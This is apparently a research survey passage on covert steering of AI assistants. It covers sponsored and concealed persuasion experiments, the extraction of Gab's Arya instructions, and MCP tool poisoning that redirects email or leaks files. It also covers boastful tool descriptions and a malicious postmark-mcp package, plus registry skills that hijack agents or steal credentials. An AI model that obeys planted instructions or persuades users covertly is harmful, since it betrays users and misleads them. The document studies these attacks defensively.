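| Persuasion | The chatbot had instructions to steer people towards them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | The same, with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | The chatbot had instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

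Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no significant difference by itself. The instruction to persuade added 34 percentage points, and the five models did not differ significantly. The builder of Trip Helper, the travel assistant from the first section, instructs it to suggest Casa Norte hotels first. If the model only lists those hotels first, that resembles chat placement, and Maya would probably choose much as she would have anyway. An instruction to talk her into a Casa Norte hotel would be more likely to change her choice.

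Salvi and colleagues also analysed how the chatbots persuaded people. The chatbots praised sponsored books in superlatives, connected them to the reader's tastes and, in the persuasion group, wrote an average of 67 more words about them than about the others. They rarely made things up. They also attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly, and these two techniques were the most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book. The techniques may not have caused those choices, because the models adapted them to each conversation. But the association suggests why the promotion was hard to spot. Maya might become suspicious if a chatbot praised one hotel enthusiastically, but probably not if it described a rival hotel flatly.

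Chatbots instructed to hide their intent personalised their praise less often and described the other books more fully. The sponsor's result was about 20 points lower than with unrestrained persuasion, but still 14 points higher than with chat placement.

### What the readers noticed

After choosing, participants said whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, averaged over all participants. People who reported no bias scored zero.

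The persuasion group's score of 17.9% in the table is the share of participants who reported bias (22.3%) multiplied by the share of the books they named that were sponsored (80.1%). Most of those who reported bias could identify its source, but more than three-quarters of the group reported none. With concealment, only 14.6% reported any bias.

The 35.1% for the group with labels is harder to interpret. These participants had seen the word "Sponsored" beside the promoted books, so missing information can hardly explain the low score. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels but didn't apply them when judging the chatbot. Alternatively, some participants may have thought that an openly labelled advertisement was not bias. They would have answered "no" and scored zero, even if they knew which books had sponsors.

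### Whether sponsored advice can still suit the buyer

Defenders of sponsored advice could argue that a promoted book may also be good. In this experiment, the promoted book was usually a reasonable match for the reader's request, since it came from the top five results.

The researchers tested how much people valued the book they had chosen by offering each of them $1 in its place. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books had sponsors and offered the choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, equivalent to roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. The share fell by 3.2 points with chat placement and hardly changed with search placement.

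Salvi and colleagues conclude from the similar rates that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. The rates are evidence that people didn't leave with books they disliked. But about two-thirds of the participants preferred a dollar to a book, even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, so most of them can't have cared much which one they got. People may be easier to steer when so little depends on the choice. A single price is also a crude measure, because a reader steered from a book she valued at $8 to one she valued at $3 would turn down the dollar for either.

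Random sponsorship probably made the experiment gentler than a real market. A hotel chain might pay for promotion because its rooms are hard to fill, and its hotels need not be among the five best for Maya. Her father uses a wheelchair. Suppose Casa Norte has steps at the entrance and a rival has a ramp. If the assistant lists Casa Norte first but describes both hotels fully, she can still find the ramp. If it is instructed to sell Casa Norte and gives the rival only half a line, she may not. The defence works when promotion leaves the other options properly described, but the persuading chatbots did not describe them properly. A sponsor could instead pay to reach only the people its product suits. That might be better for buyers, although Salvi and colleagues expect it would also make the persuasion stronger.

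### Everyday advice with a hidden aim

People also ask assistants about their health, work and relationships, so a hidden instruction could affect more than what they buy. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain discuss a practical question with GPT-4o. (This is not the team that audited the GPT Store.) Some assistants had a harmful hidden aim, such as encouraging emotional dependence, overwork or unnecessary spending. Others had the opposite aim, such as pointing out cheaper options, and the rest had no hidden aim.

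Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they believed a statement related to the hidden aim. Assistants with harmful aims moved beliefs in the intended direction by 9.7 points when they had no information about the user and by 10.4 points when they had a personal profile, a difference that was not significant. With no hidden aim, beliefs moved by 1.4 points on average, and assistants with benevolent aims produced no significant movement in the intended direction.

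Shen and colleagues conclude that manipulation is most dangerous when it serves harmful ends. But they also suggest that many people may already have agreed that rest is important or that cheaper products are worth considering, which left an assistant arguing for these things little room to change their minds. To test whether harmful aims are inherently more persuasive, researchers would need pairs of statements that people believe equally at the start.

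The more useful finding is that the researchers found no effect from the personal profile. A publisher who wants to steer people does not seem to need their data first, at least over a single conversation of five to ten exchanges. The researchers avoided extreme subjects for ethical reasons. They measured stated beliefs, so the study does not show whether anyone spent more money or worked longer hours afterwards.

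### Political opinions, and how long they last

In most political experiments, paid participants discuss an issue with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side. These chatbots noticeably shift participants' views, and part of the shift lasts for weeks.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked with a chatbot for nine minutes on average. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate persuasive effect remained a month later. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment with 5,198 people on an immigration proposal. The chatbot's effect on opinions was 0.363 points on the researchers' scale immediately and 0.206 points after five weeks. A video of a teacher explaining their support for the policy was about as persuasive.

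Most of the effect disappears over longer periods. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up with participants after 5 to 10 months. In its first two studies, the chatbot's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had started at 7.3 points and was no longer detectable.

All of these people had agreed to talk about politics. Someone who uses an assistant for recipes and emails gives it far fewer chances to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this by building their own assistant and paying 3,160 registered voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed one group's assistant to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, but to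 raise the subject only where it fitted naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale (0.034 standard deviations), while the single open conversation moved them by about 0.49 points (0.36 standard deviations). Velez and colleagues estimate that if the proposal had been on a ballot, the hidden instruction would have changed the vote by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation by 21 points.

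One reason is that basic income seldom came up. The assistant mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested questions to create openings. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation. But people who gave the assistant more openings were no more persuaded, so the small number of mentions can't be the whole explanation.

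The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some people had last seen a hidden argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the hidden argument in the final 24 hours, the hidden instruction's effect was 0.099 standard deviations, still less than a third of the open conversation's effect. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data.

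A smaller test in the same project suggests that a hidden instruction can work well when users are certain to discuss its subject. In the third week, the researchers paid all participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For some of them, the assistant had a hidden instruction to present social media favourably. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

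This matters for Maya because she opens Trip Helper to ask about hotels. A publisher that wants to promote a hotel doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up or steer the conversation toward it. She may also book within minutes, so it matters little to the sponsor if the effect has faded by the next month. The weak result for hidden political persuasion is therefore little comfort to people who use shopping assistants, though it is more reassuring about a general assistant whose owner wants to change how people vote.

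Such an owner could make the assistant push harder, but would risk discovery. In May 2025 Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, where users could easily notice it. Even when an assistant had only the restrained instruction about basic income, its users rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it than other users were, although they trusted it and used it about as much.

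### Gab's Arya and open advocacy

At least one company has given a public chatbot a list of political positions to hold. In *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust*, Gilbert reported in 2024 on Arya, the default chatbot of the far-right social network Gab. Prompts designed to reveal Arya's instructions produced a text instructing it to oppose vaccines and to believe that Holocaust accounts are exaggerated, that climate change is a scam and that the 2020 American election was rigged.

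This text came from the chatbot itself, so some of it may be invented. Still, the positions are specific and fit the network. An actual instruction is also stronger evidence of intent than slanted answers, because a chatbot can pick up political views without any instruction, either from its training text or from the workers who score its answers, as Jewish World Review's *AI politically biased* explains.

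Arya's advocacy is partly open and partly concealed. People who go to a far-right network for a chatbot can expect far-right opinions. But the instructions were phrased as the chatbot's own beliefs, so a user who asked about vaccines could get an answer without learning that Gab had dictated it. According to *Gab AI*, published by FCAS, a campaign against antisemitism, users of X have also been able to call Arya into public discussions since July 2025, and it has written tens of thousands of replies. Other people in those discussions did not choose Gab and may know nothing about it.

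No experiment has measured Arya's effect on its readers. The political experiments with willing participants are a poor guide to that effect, because most of Gab's users probably already agreed with much of Arya's output.

### Whether labels and warnings help

The labels in the book experiment appeared to do little. The share of sponsored choices was 61.2% without them and 55.5% with them, which was not a significant difference. Given the margins of error that Salvi and colleagues report, the true reduction could plausibly have been anything from nothing to about 12 points. The comparison is also less certain because the two groups took part in separate studies, about two weeks apart. Labels may sometimes have helped the sponsor, because some chatbots presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

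Warnings did better in political experiments. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy and had instructions to hide its goal. One group saw a prominent label, modelled on a new European Union rule, that identified the content as AI-generated. The label made no difference, probably because at least 98% of people in every group, including the one without a label, knew they were talking to an AI. Opinions changed half as much in another group, which also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

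A general warning apparently protects people almost as well as one that also names the side a chatbot will take. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that people can prompt AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present one side of an issue. Warnings cut persuasion by about 48%. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would take brought no significant further benefit. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general.

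The largest reduction came from a more elaborate interface. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested 488 people with an assistant that had harmful hidden aims like those in the earlier study. After the assistant's third reply, half of them saw a notice that it might be manipulative. From then on, a tag appeared under each manipulative reply, and clicking it highlighted the relevant phrase and explained the tactic and the aim behind it. Beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the hidden aim with this interface and 15.3 without it.

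| What people were told | Subject | Shift without it | Shift with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This is AI-generated | British policies | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | None |
| The chatbot will promote some products, which carry labels | Books | 34.4 points above chat placement | 28.7 points above chat placement | 17%, not significant |
| AI can be prompted to persuade | American politics | About 8 points | About 4 points | About 48% |
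| The chatbot's aim and instructions | British policies | 12.6 points | 6.3 points | 50% |
| Which replies are manipulative, and why | Everyday advice | 15.3 points | 3.3 points | 78% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable. The experiments on politics and everyday advice had no group that talked to a neutral chatbot, so the shifts may include some change that would have happened anyway. For example, Smith and colleagues had people discuss a statement they had initially rated low, and low ratings tend to rise a little when people rate again. The 12-point difference between the study's two groups is therefore more dependable than the 78%.

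The readers who saw the book labels, which gave only a product's status, also received a warning that the chatbot would promote some books. Not knowing the assistant's purpose may therefore not explain why the labels failed, and the subject may matter more. People who discuss politics often have a position to defend, and a warning gives them a reason to defend it. Someone choosing between unfamiliar novels has no such position and depends on the chatbot for most of what she knows about them. An experiment that showed shoppers the actual sales instruction, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did with their political one, would help to settle this.

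People can also recognise a push without knowing how to respond. Even with the tags in view, participants in the DISARM experiment went along with the assistant without resistance in about 40% of their messages and questioned its motives in fewer than 5%. Each of these tests covered a single session, and people might learn to ignore a warning that appeared every day.

A bigger obstacle is that DISARM worked from the assistant's own plan, in which the model recorded its chosen tactic and aim before each reply. A dishonest publisher would not share that plan. Smith and colleagues had a separate model try to detect the tactics from the conversation alone, but it hardly agreed with human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other. The company that hosts a custom assistant can read the builder's instructions, so it doesn't have to infer the aim from the conversation. It could tell Maya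 that the firm behind Trip Helper has told the assistant to promote Casa Norte, though the book experiment gives some reason to doubt that she would choose differently.

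## Tool descriptions and connected services that steer the assistant

Companies other than an assistant's builder can also steer it. Trip Helper looks for rooms through a hotel-search company's tool, and that company wrote the tool's description. Such a description can contain instructions unrelated to the tool, or praise that makes the model prefer the tool to an equally good rival. The service behind a tool can also do things that the description doesn't mention.

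### How a connected tool works

A service that offers a tool sends the assistant the tool's name, a description and a list of the inputs the tool needs, such as a city and two dates. The assistant's software gives this text to the model along with the conversation. When Maya asks for a hotel in Porto, the model compares her request with the descriptions of all the available tools and decides whether to call one. If it does, it fills in the inputs, the software sends them to the service, and the result comes back to the model as more text.

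Many assistants, including Claude, ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, can connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server, and it can run on the publisher's machine or the user's own. *Ads for Agents* (2026) confirmed that MCP servers responded at 101,363 addresses.

Users see much less of a tool's description than the model receives. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) reports that a typical program shows the tools' names, and sometimes their descriptions, when the user first connects a server. Once the user clicks "allow", the model receives the full text at every turn. That text can be very long. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) describes a server with 80 tools whose descriptions and input lists take up about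 55,000 tokens. In ordinary prose that would be roughly 40,000 words, or about three hours' reading.

### What the first ChatGPT plugins did

The problem is older than MCP. In 2023, outside companies connected services to ChatGPT through OpenAI's plugins, the forerunners of custom GPTs. Each plugin had one description for the model and another for people, and the two could differ. In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) examined 268 of these plugins and tested the ones that looked risky.

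The description of Expedia's plugin told ChatGPT to use it for every travel question. When researchers installed it alongside plugins from Trip.com and Klook and asked about travel, ChatGPT used Expedia's without asking which they preferred. They judged that 14 plugins could take over all questions on a topic in this way. Trip Helper's hotel-search tool has a similar description, which says that it suits any question about lodging.

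Another plugin, AMZPRO, helped people write Amazon product listings, and its description told ChatGPT always to reply in English. ChatGPT normally answers in the user's language, but with AMZPRO switched on, it answered a non-English question in English, even though it had not used the plugin. The publisher probably wanted English listings and meant no harm, but the case shows that a tool's description can affect a conversation even when the model doesn't call the tool.

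Iqbal and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, which replied that the issues posed no security risk to its platform. The issues put users and competing suppliers at risk, though OpenAI may have been right about the platform itself.

### Orders hidden in a description

*MCP Security Notification*, published by the security company Invariant Labs on 1 April 2025, describes two experiments with Cursor, a programming assistant. In the first, the description of a tool that added two numbers contained instructions to read private files and pass their contents along as an extra input. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window did not show everything it was about to send.

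In the second experiment, the researchers connected the adding tool and a trustworthy email service. The adding tool's description contained an instruction about email, and Cursor then sent every message to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. Cursor never used the adding tool, so a user checking the record would have found only calls to the email service. Invariant named such attacks *tool poisoning*. They work partly because tool documentation can carry the same authority as the builder's instructions.

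*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models follow malicious instructions hidden in tool descriptions. Its 1,348 test cases, built on 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, each paired an innocent request with an added, poisoned tool. An attack succeeded if the model tried to carry out the harmful action with one of the server's legitimate tools. The average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%. The rate was highest for OpenAI's o1-mini (72.8%) and lowest for a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 (5.1%), with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 34.3%.

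The most successful attacks, which worked 46.7% of the time, changed a detail of something the user had asked for, such as the address on an email. The user wanted an email sent, so the action itself doesn't look wrong. Models almost never recognised the attack and refused. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3% of cases. When attacks failed, it was usually because the model had ignored the instruction.

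Wang and colleagues conclude, as Zhang and colleagues did about instruction backdoors, that more capable models are often easier to fool. Their evidence is good for reasoning, since switching on Qwen3's step-by-step reasoning raised the attack's success rate by between 22 and 35 percentage points, depending on the model's size. The evidence is weaker for size, since the 14-billion-parameter version was harder to fool than the 8-billion one, and the largest was harder to fool than the next largest.

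The benchmark recorded what the models tried to do, without a user who might have stopped them, and all its models date from 2025 or earlier. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) later tested seven programs that use MCP, rather than models alone, against four kinds of poisoned description. It found strong safeguards in Claude Desktop, while Cursor was highly susceptible to several of the attacks. According to a companion paper, *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), the tests took place in November 2025. Claude Desktop was running Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Cursor its default selection of models, so the comparison can't separate the program's effect from the model's.

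Attackers have also improved. SkillSafe's *MCP Tool Poisoning*, a secondary account, cites a January 2026 paper in which an automated attack succeeded up to 84.2% of the time across 12 agents. Because that figure is a maximum, it should be compared with the 72.8% for o1-mini rather than with the average.

### Descriptions written to win

A supplier can benefit from its tool's description without hiding an instruction in it. If several tools can do the same job, the model has to pick one, and it has little to go on except what the suppliers have written about their own tools.

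Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models two identical tools and changed only the description of one. When the descriptions were identical too, GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders. The table shows the ratio of correct uses of the edited tool to correct uses of the original.

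| Change to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Says the tool is the most effective and asks the model to use it whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Says the tool is actively maintained | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Says over 100,000 people trust it | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Adds an example of its use | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Uses a more professional tone | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Combines several changes | 12.2 | 11.2 |

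The sentence in the first row is easy to add, and nobody checks whether it is true. It hardly affected how often GPT-4.1 completed the task, since the two tools were the same. Users would therefore have had no reason to complain, and the supplier of the tool that wasn't chosen would not have known about the requests it never received.

In ordinary catalogues, competing tools already have different descriptions. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, assembled ten groups of five real services that did the same job, such as forecasting the weather, and wrote 100 requests for each group that any of the five could handle. They rotated the order so that each service came first equally often. If the model had no preference, each service would get a fifth of the requests. They measured the departure from that with this formula, where *K* is the number of services and *Pᵢ* is the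 share that service *i* received:

bias = ½ × Σ |*Pᵢ* − 1/*K*|

If one weather service gets 60% of the requests and the other four get 10% each, the bias is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4, so 40% of the requests would have to go to a different service to make the shares equal. In the experiment, the seven models' average bias towards particular services ranged from 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, DeepSeek had the strongest preference for services near the top of the list.

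The two studies seem to disagree about promotional language, but they tested different things. Blankenstein and colleagues counted words such as "efficient" in descriptions that suppliers had already written, and found that promotional words had little consistent effect. The Maryland team behind the first study added a direct request to be chosen. A model could easily ignore a promotional adjective but follow a direct request. Blankenstein and colleagues also found that models chose a service more often when its description resembled the user's request. That link was fairly weak, and the features they measured explained less than 40% of the variation in how often models chose a service.

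### Why suppliers should care

Many services charge for each request, so a model's habits affect which services get paid. Five of the seven models in *BiasBusters* tended to favour the same services, so a weather company that one assistant overlooks can't rely on the others to replace the lost income. Established firms may also benefit because models are already familiar with them. When the researchers further trained a small Qwen3 model on text full of one service's details, that service's share of requests rose from 0.6% to about 12%.

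A tool with a clear, accurate description has a fair advantage, because it is easier to use correctly. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found that servers that met its standard of quality were up to 260% more likely to be chosen over equivalent ones. Clear writing also helps before the model chooses, when an assistant searches a large catalogue and shows the model only a few tools. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) warns that such a search may systematically miss poorly described tools. A small firm can fix that by writing better descriptions, but it can't honestly match a rival's false claim to be the best.

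If boastful descriptions get tools used more, every provider has a reason to write them. In the Maryland study, tools with boastful descriptions were used correctly in 81.8% of cases on average across ten models, against 7.3% for the plain originals. But when a tool with only the boast competed against one with the boast and all the other changes, the two nearly tied, at 36.8% and 38.3%. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) compares this to a market in which buyers can't judge quality before they pay. If nobody can verify the descriptions in a catalogue, they may become useless to the model.

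Suppose a second hotel-search service records which entrances have steps, while Trip Helper's usual one doesn't. If the usual service's description is more forcefully worded, Trip Helper sends Maya's request there. She doesn't get the information about steps, and she never learns that there was another service to choose.

Blankenstein and colleagues tested a simple remedy. A small model first picked out the services able to handle the request, and the software then chose among them at random. Their combined measure of bias, which averages the preference for particular services and the preference for list positions, fell from 0.380 to 0.094. The small model almost never included an unsuitable service, though it left out about 11% of suitable ones. Random choice works well for interchangeable services such as weather forecasts, but it would pick Maya's two hotel services equally often although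 one is better for her. Faghih and colleagues would rather give models a trustworthy record of how each tool has performed. That would reward quality, but a new supplier would start with no record.

Payment may soon complicate the choice further. *Ads for Agents* traced 173 advertising networks that operate through MCP and place advertisements in the results that tools return. The paper proposes labeling each advertisement, but the assistant would read the label first, so Maya would benefit only if the assistant passed it on.

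### The email service that copied its users' mail

The postmark-mcp incident of September 2025 differed from the experiments on poisoning and selection because the problem was in the program, not the text. The tool's description could have looked accurate without revealing it.

Postmark is a service that companies use to send emails such as receipts and password resets. It had made its own MCP server available on the code-sharing site GitHub. Somebody copied that code and published it under the same name on npm, a public catalogue of JavaScript packages, where Postmark had not yet put an official version. The main dates are as follows:

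- **15 September:** The developer "phanpak" uploads the package to npm, according to The Hacker News (2025). Fifteen versions send emails normally.
- **17 September:** Version 1.0.16 adds one line of code, which sends a blind copy of every email to an address under the publisher's control.
- **25 September:** The security company Koi reports the change. It had contacted the developer, who did not answer but deleted the package from npm.
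- **26 September:** A public database of software flaws lists the package as malicious in OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025).

Deleting the package did not remove it from computers where people had already installed it, so those copies could keep forwarding mail. The assistant had no way to notice, because the tool added the extra recipient itself after the assistant asked it to send a message. The assistant learned only that the message had been sent.

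Koi, which sells protection against malicious packages, called this the first malicious MCP server found in real use. It estimated that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, which made about 300 organisations. At 10 to 50 emails a day from each, the publisher would have received 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Koi called this a guess. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* repeats the figure of 300 organisations but derives it from 15,000 users, which must be a mistake, since 20% of 15,000 is 3,000.

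The Hacker News put total downloads at 1,643. Applying Koi's 20% figure for active downloads to that total gives about 330 organisations. The download count is a stronger part of the estimate than the 20%, the assumption that each active download was a separate organisation, or the number of emails. None of these figures is a count of messages the publisher received.

Koi warned of tools that behave well for months and then become malicious, but all fifteen harmless versions of this package appeared within about two days. People more likely trusted it because it worked, bore a known company's name and came from a developer with a convincing profile and 31 other packages. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) points out that using the genuine version from GitHub would have avoided the harm. Postmark tells customers to trust only tools listed in its official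 documentation.

In June 2026, OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) recorded another case of impersonation, in which a package used the name of an official MCP server for databases and sent information about the user's computer to an outside address as soon as it was installed.

### What the defences can stop

Invariant Labs recommended showing users the full tool descriptions. Rashidi tested eight ways of planting instructions in what a server sends and found that seven would be visible to a reviewer who saw the text on screen. The eighth used hidden characters that reached the model but did not appear on screen, so a program would also have to reveal those characters. An automatic filter that looked for suspicious phrases missed four of the eight but raised no false alarms on 25 ordinary descriptions. No people took part in the test, so "visible" means only that someone could have seen the instruction.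 Few users would find it among the descriptions of 80 tools.

Reading a tool's description once is not enough if the server can change it afterwards. Rashidi found that MCP did not require a new approval in any of the eight cases, even after a description had changed. MCP lets a server announce that its tools have changed, but the announcement only prompts the assistant to fetch the new list. Individual products can be stricter. Invariant Labs suggested that they store a digital fingerprint of the approved description and stop if the new one doesn't match. That should reliably catch an altered description, but people who see many approval requests may click through them. Rashidi tested only for the lack of such a check, not how users respond to one.

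A fingerprint of the description would not have caught the change in postmark-mcp, which was in the code. Keeping the whole package at a fixed version would have protected people who had installed an earlier one, until they chose to update. (A later section covers whether marketplaces review new versions.) Neither measure helps much when the code runs on the publisher's machine, because the publisher can change it without sending the user anything new.

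Another approach is to stop relying on the supplier's description. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) describes TRUSTDESC, a system that writes a tool's description from its code. In principle, this would remove both planted instructions and unsupported claims, and it might have revealed the blind copies. However, the system needs access to the code, which a company that runs its tool remotely may not give.

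Limiting permissions means giving each tool access only to what its job requires. Iqbal and colleagues proposed this in 2023, along with isolating plugins from one another, but tested neither measure. Permission limits help against a tool that tries to read files it doesn't need. They would have done little against postmark-mcp, which needed permission to send email, unless they also restricted who could receive it. They would also fail against the attacks in *MCPTox*, where the poisoned tool never ran and the model did the harm using other tools' legitimate permissions.

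Separating tools addresses that weakness more directly. If the model can't see the adding tool's description while it writes an email, the description can't change the address. The programmer Simon Willison argues that it is dangerous to combine private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out, and that MCP makes this easy to do. Keeping those three apart should prevent many data thefts, but it would not make the assistant's choice between competing hotel services fairer.

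Separation also takes away some of what people want from an assistant. Maya wants Trip Helper to use what it remembers about her father's wheelchair when it searches for rooms, but that means passing private information to an outside company. The assistant could ask her first, as long as the request showed exactly what it would send and to whom, which Cursor's approval window did not do.

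## Malicious skills in public registries

The publisher of postmark-mcp had to change a program to copy people's mail, but the publisher of an agent skill can do it with a few sentences, because the agent treats a skill's text as directions for its work. In a February 2026 study, Liu and colleagues found an email skill that instructed the agent to copy messages to an outside address without asking or telling the user. It was one of 157 skills they confirmed as malicious out of 98,380, or about 0.16%. Later counts by security companies reach 18.5%, largely because they examined different collections.

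### What a skill contains and what it can reach

A skill's folder is built around one text file, which contains a name, a short description and the instructions. An agent loads the folder in stages so that the model doesn't have to process the full text of every skill at every turn. At the start of a session, the software gives the model only the name and description of each installed skill. If a request seems to fit a skill, the agent opens its full instructions, and it runs a script or opens another file only when the instructions call for it.

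Suppose Omar, who runs the online kitchen shop, installs a skill that turns suppliers' invoices into a spreadsheet. Usually the model receives only one sentence about the skill. When he asks about an invoice, the agent reads the instructions and starts the skill's script. The script runs with Omar's permissions, so it can open any file he can, including his customer list and the access keys for his shop's website. A custom GPT runs on OpenAI's servers and has no such access.

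Liu and colleagues report that skills typically get this access when they are installed, with little checking or confirmation, so an attacker who gets a skill installed doesn't need to break into the machine. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) adds that people have learned to accept setup steps, such as installing another program, because many legitimate skills include them.

### From 98,380 skills to 157

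Liu and colleagues narrowed the collection in three stages. They began with 14 patterns of suspicious behaviour, such as gathering passwords or sending data to an outside address. Software searched the scripts for these patterns, and GPT-5.2 read the written instructions for attempts to override the user or steer the agent into unsafe actions.

They then ran each suspicious skill on an isolated test machine for up to 60 seconds, with the fake credentials in place, and recorded what it opened and where it connected. Finally, two of the researchers independently reviewed every skill that had done something suspicious, and they agreed 94.5% of the time.

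| Stage | Skills left | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from the two registries | 98,380 | 100% |
| Matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Behaved suspiciously when run | 762 | 0.8% |
| Confirmed as malicious | 157 | 0.16% |

The reviewers rejected 605 of the 762. Most of these were legitimate tools whose normal behavior looks suspicious, such as password managers and programs that test network security. Scans that only read the files therefore produce alarming figures. Liu and colleagues cite earlier scans that rated 10.7% of skills as critical and 26.1% as potentially risky, but those scans could not distinguish an attack from careless programming or a legitimate tool.

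The paper measures this difference as precision, the share of flagged skills that are malicious. It reports 99.6% for the procedure that includes running the skills and at most 1.1% for methods that only read them. The first figure comes from a test set of 300 skills, half of them malicious. On such a set, even random flagging would be right about half the time, so the 1.1% almost certainly comes from a collection with far fewer malicious skills. The ninetyfold improvement that the paper reports is therefore not a fair comparison. The 99.6% also looks slightly high, since the paper's average of 0.6 false alarms in every 60 test skills would put precision at about 98%.

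Running the skills still clearly helped. The team's first stage flagged 4,287 skills, of which only 3.7% were later confirmed as malicious. A registry that deleted everything flagged at that stage would have removed about 26 other skills for each confirmed malicious one.

### Thieves, hijackers and one busy publisher

Liu and colleagues call 110 of the malicious skills "Data Thieves". These fetch and run outside code, usually to collect passwords or access keys and send them to the publisher. Another 16 are "Agent Hijackers", which use written instructions to override the agent's safety rules or the user's wishes. Eight skills do both, and the remaining 23 fit neither description.

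The email skill hijacked the agent. Another skill was disguised as a safety tool that would make AI more truthful, but its instructions overrode the agent's normal limits. A third offered a connection to Slack and barred the agent from using the function for asking its user questions. A programmer who read that rule would probably object to it, whereas an agent may comply.

Several of the 157 are real examples of problems that researchers had demonstrated elsewhere. Two stayed inactive until a codeword appeared, much like the backdoored assistants that Zhang and colleagues built in the laboratory. One sent all the user's traffic with Claude through the publisher's server, as a shared agent could in the AgentSmith demonstration. Another copied a legitimate skill for making presentations and added only three lines, which led the agent to upload the user's files.

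Thieves and hijackers overlap in their methods, although the labels suggest that thieves work through code and hijackers through text. The researchers identified 632 separate harmful elements in the 157 skills, with 84.2% in the main instruction file and 8.5% in scripts. A thief can store code on a remote server and use a written instruction to make the agent fetch it.

A single publisher made 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%). Each imitated a different brand, across 15 industries including finance and healthcare, and all of them shared 26 identical lines. Their text also told users that their credentials would never be transmitted. This publisher's skills affect most of the study's totals. By the paper's figures, they include at least 75 of the 110 Data Thieves. They also explain why skillsmp.com has a higher rate of confirmed malicious skills than skills.rest, at 0.19% against 0.08%. Without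 those 85 skills, its rate would be about 0.07%.

Liu and colleagues reported all 157 skills to the registries, which had removed 147 by the time the paper was submitted and later removed the rest. They treat the removals as independent confirmation that the skills were malicious. This is fairly weak confirmation, because a registry has little reason to keep a skill once researchers have sent it evidence of an attack. Removal may also mean only that the registry stopped listing the skill. The files could remain in the public code repositories where the registry had found them, and on the computers of people who had installed them.

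### What the 0.16% leaves out

The team classed the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern as likely benign and did not run them, so the number of attacks among them is unknown.

The 4,130 skills that matched a pattern but did not make the final list are a larger source of doubt. The researchers reviewed a tenth of them by hand and found that 1.9% were attacks the tests had missed because they needed several sessions to unfold. The same share of all 4,130 would be roughly 80 more malicious skills, which would raise the overall rate to 0.24%. But 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not gone off within the 60 seconds, and the paper does not report how many of those would have done harm. If all of them would, the rate would be about 4%. The true figure is probably much closer to 0.24%, since many legitimate programs also wait for some condition before they act.

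The two registries also exclude private repositories, skills shared directly between people, skills used only inside a company, and AI companies' official curated collections. Official collections are probably safer than an open registry. Directly shared skills could be safer or riskier, depending on who shares them.

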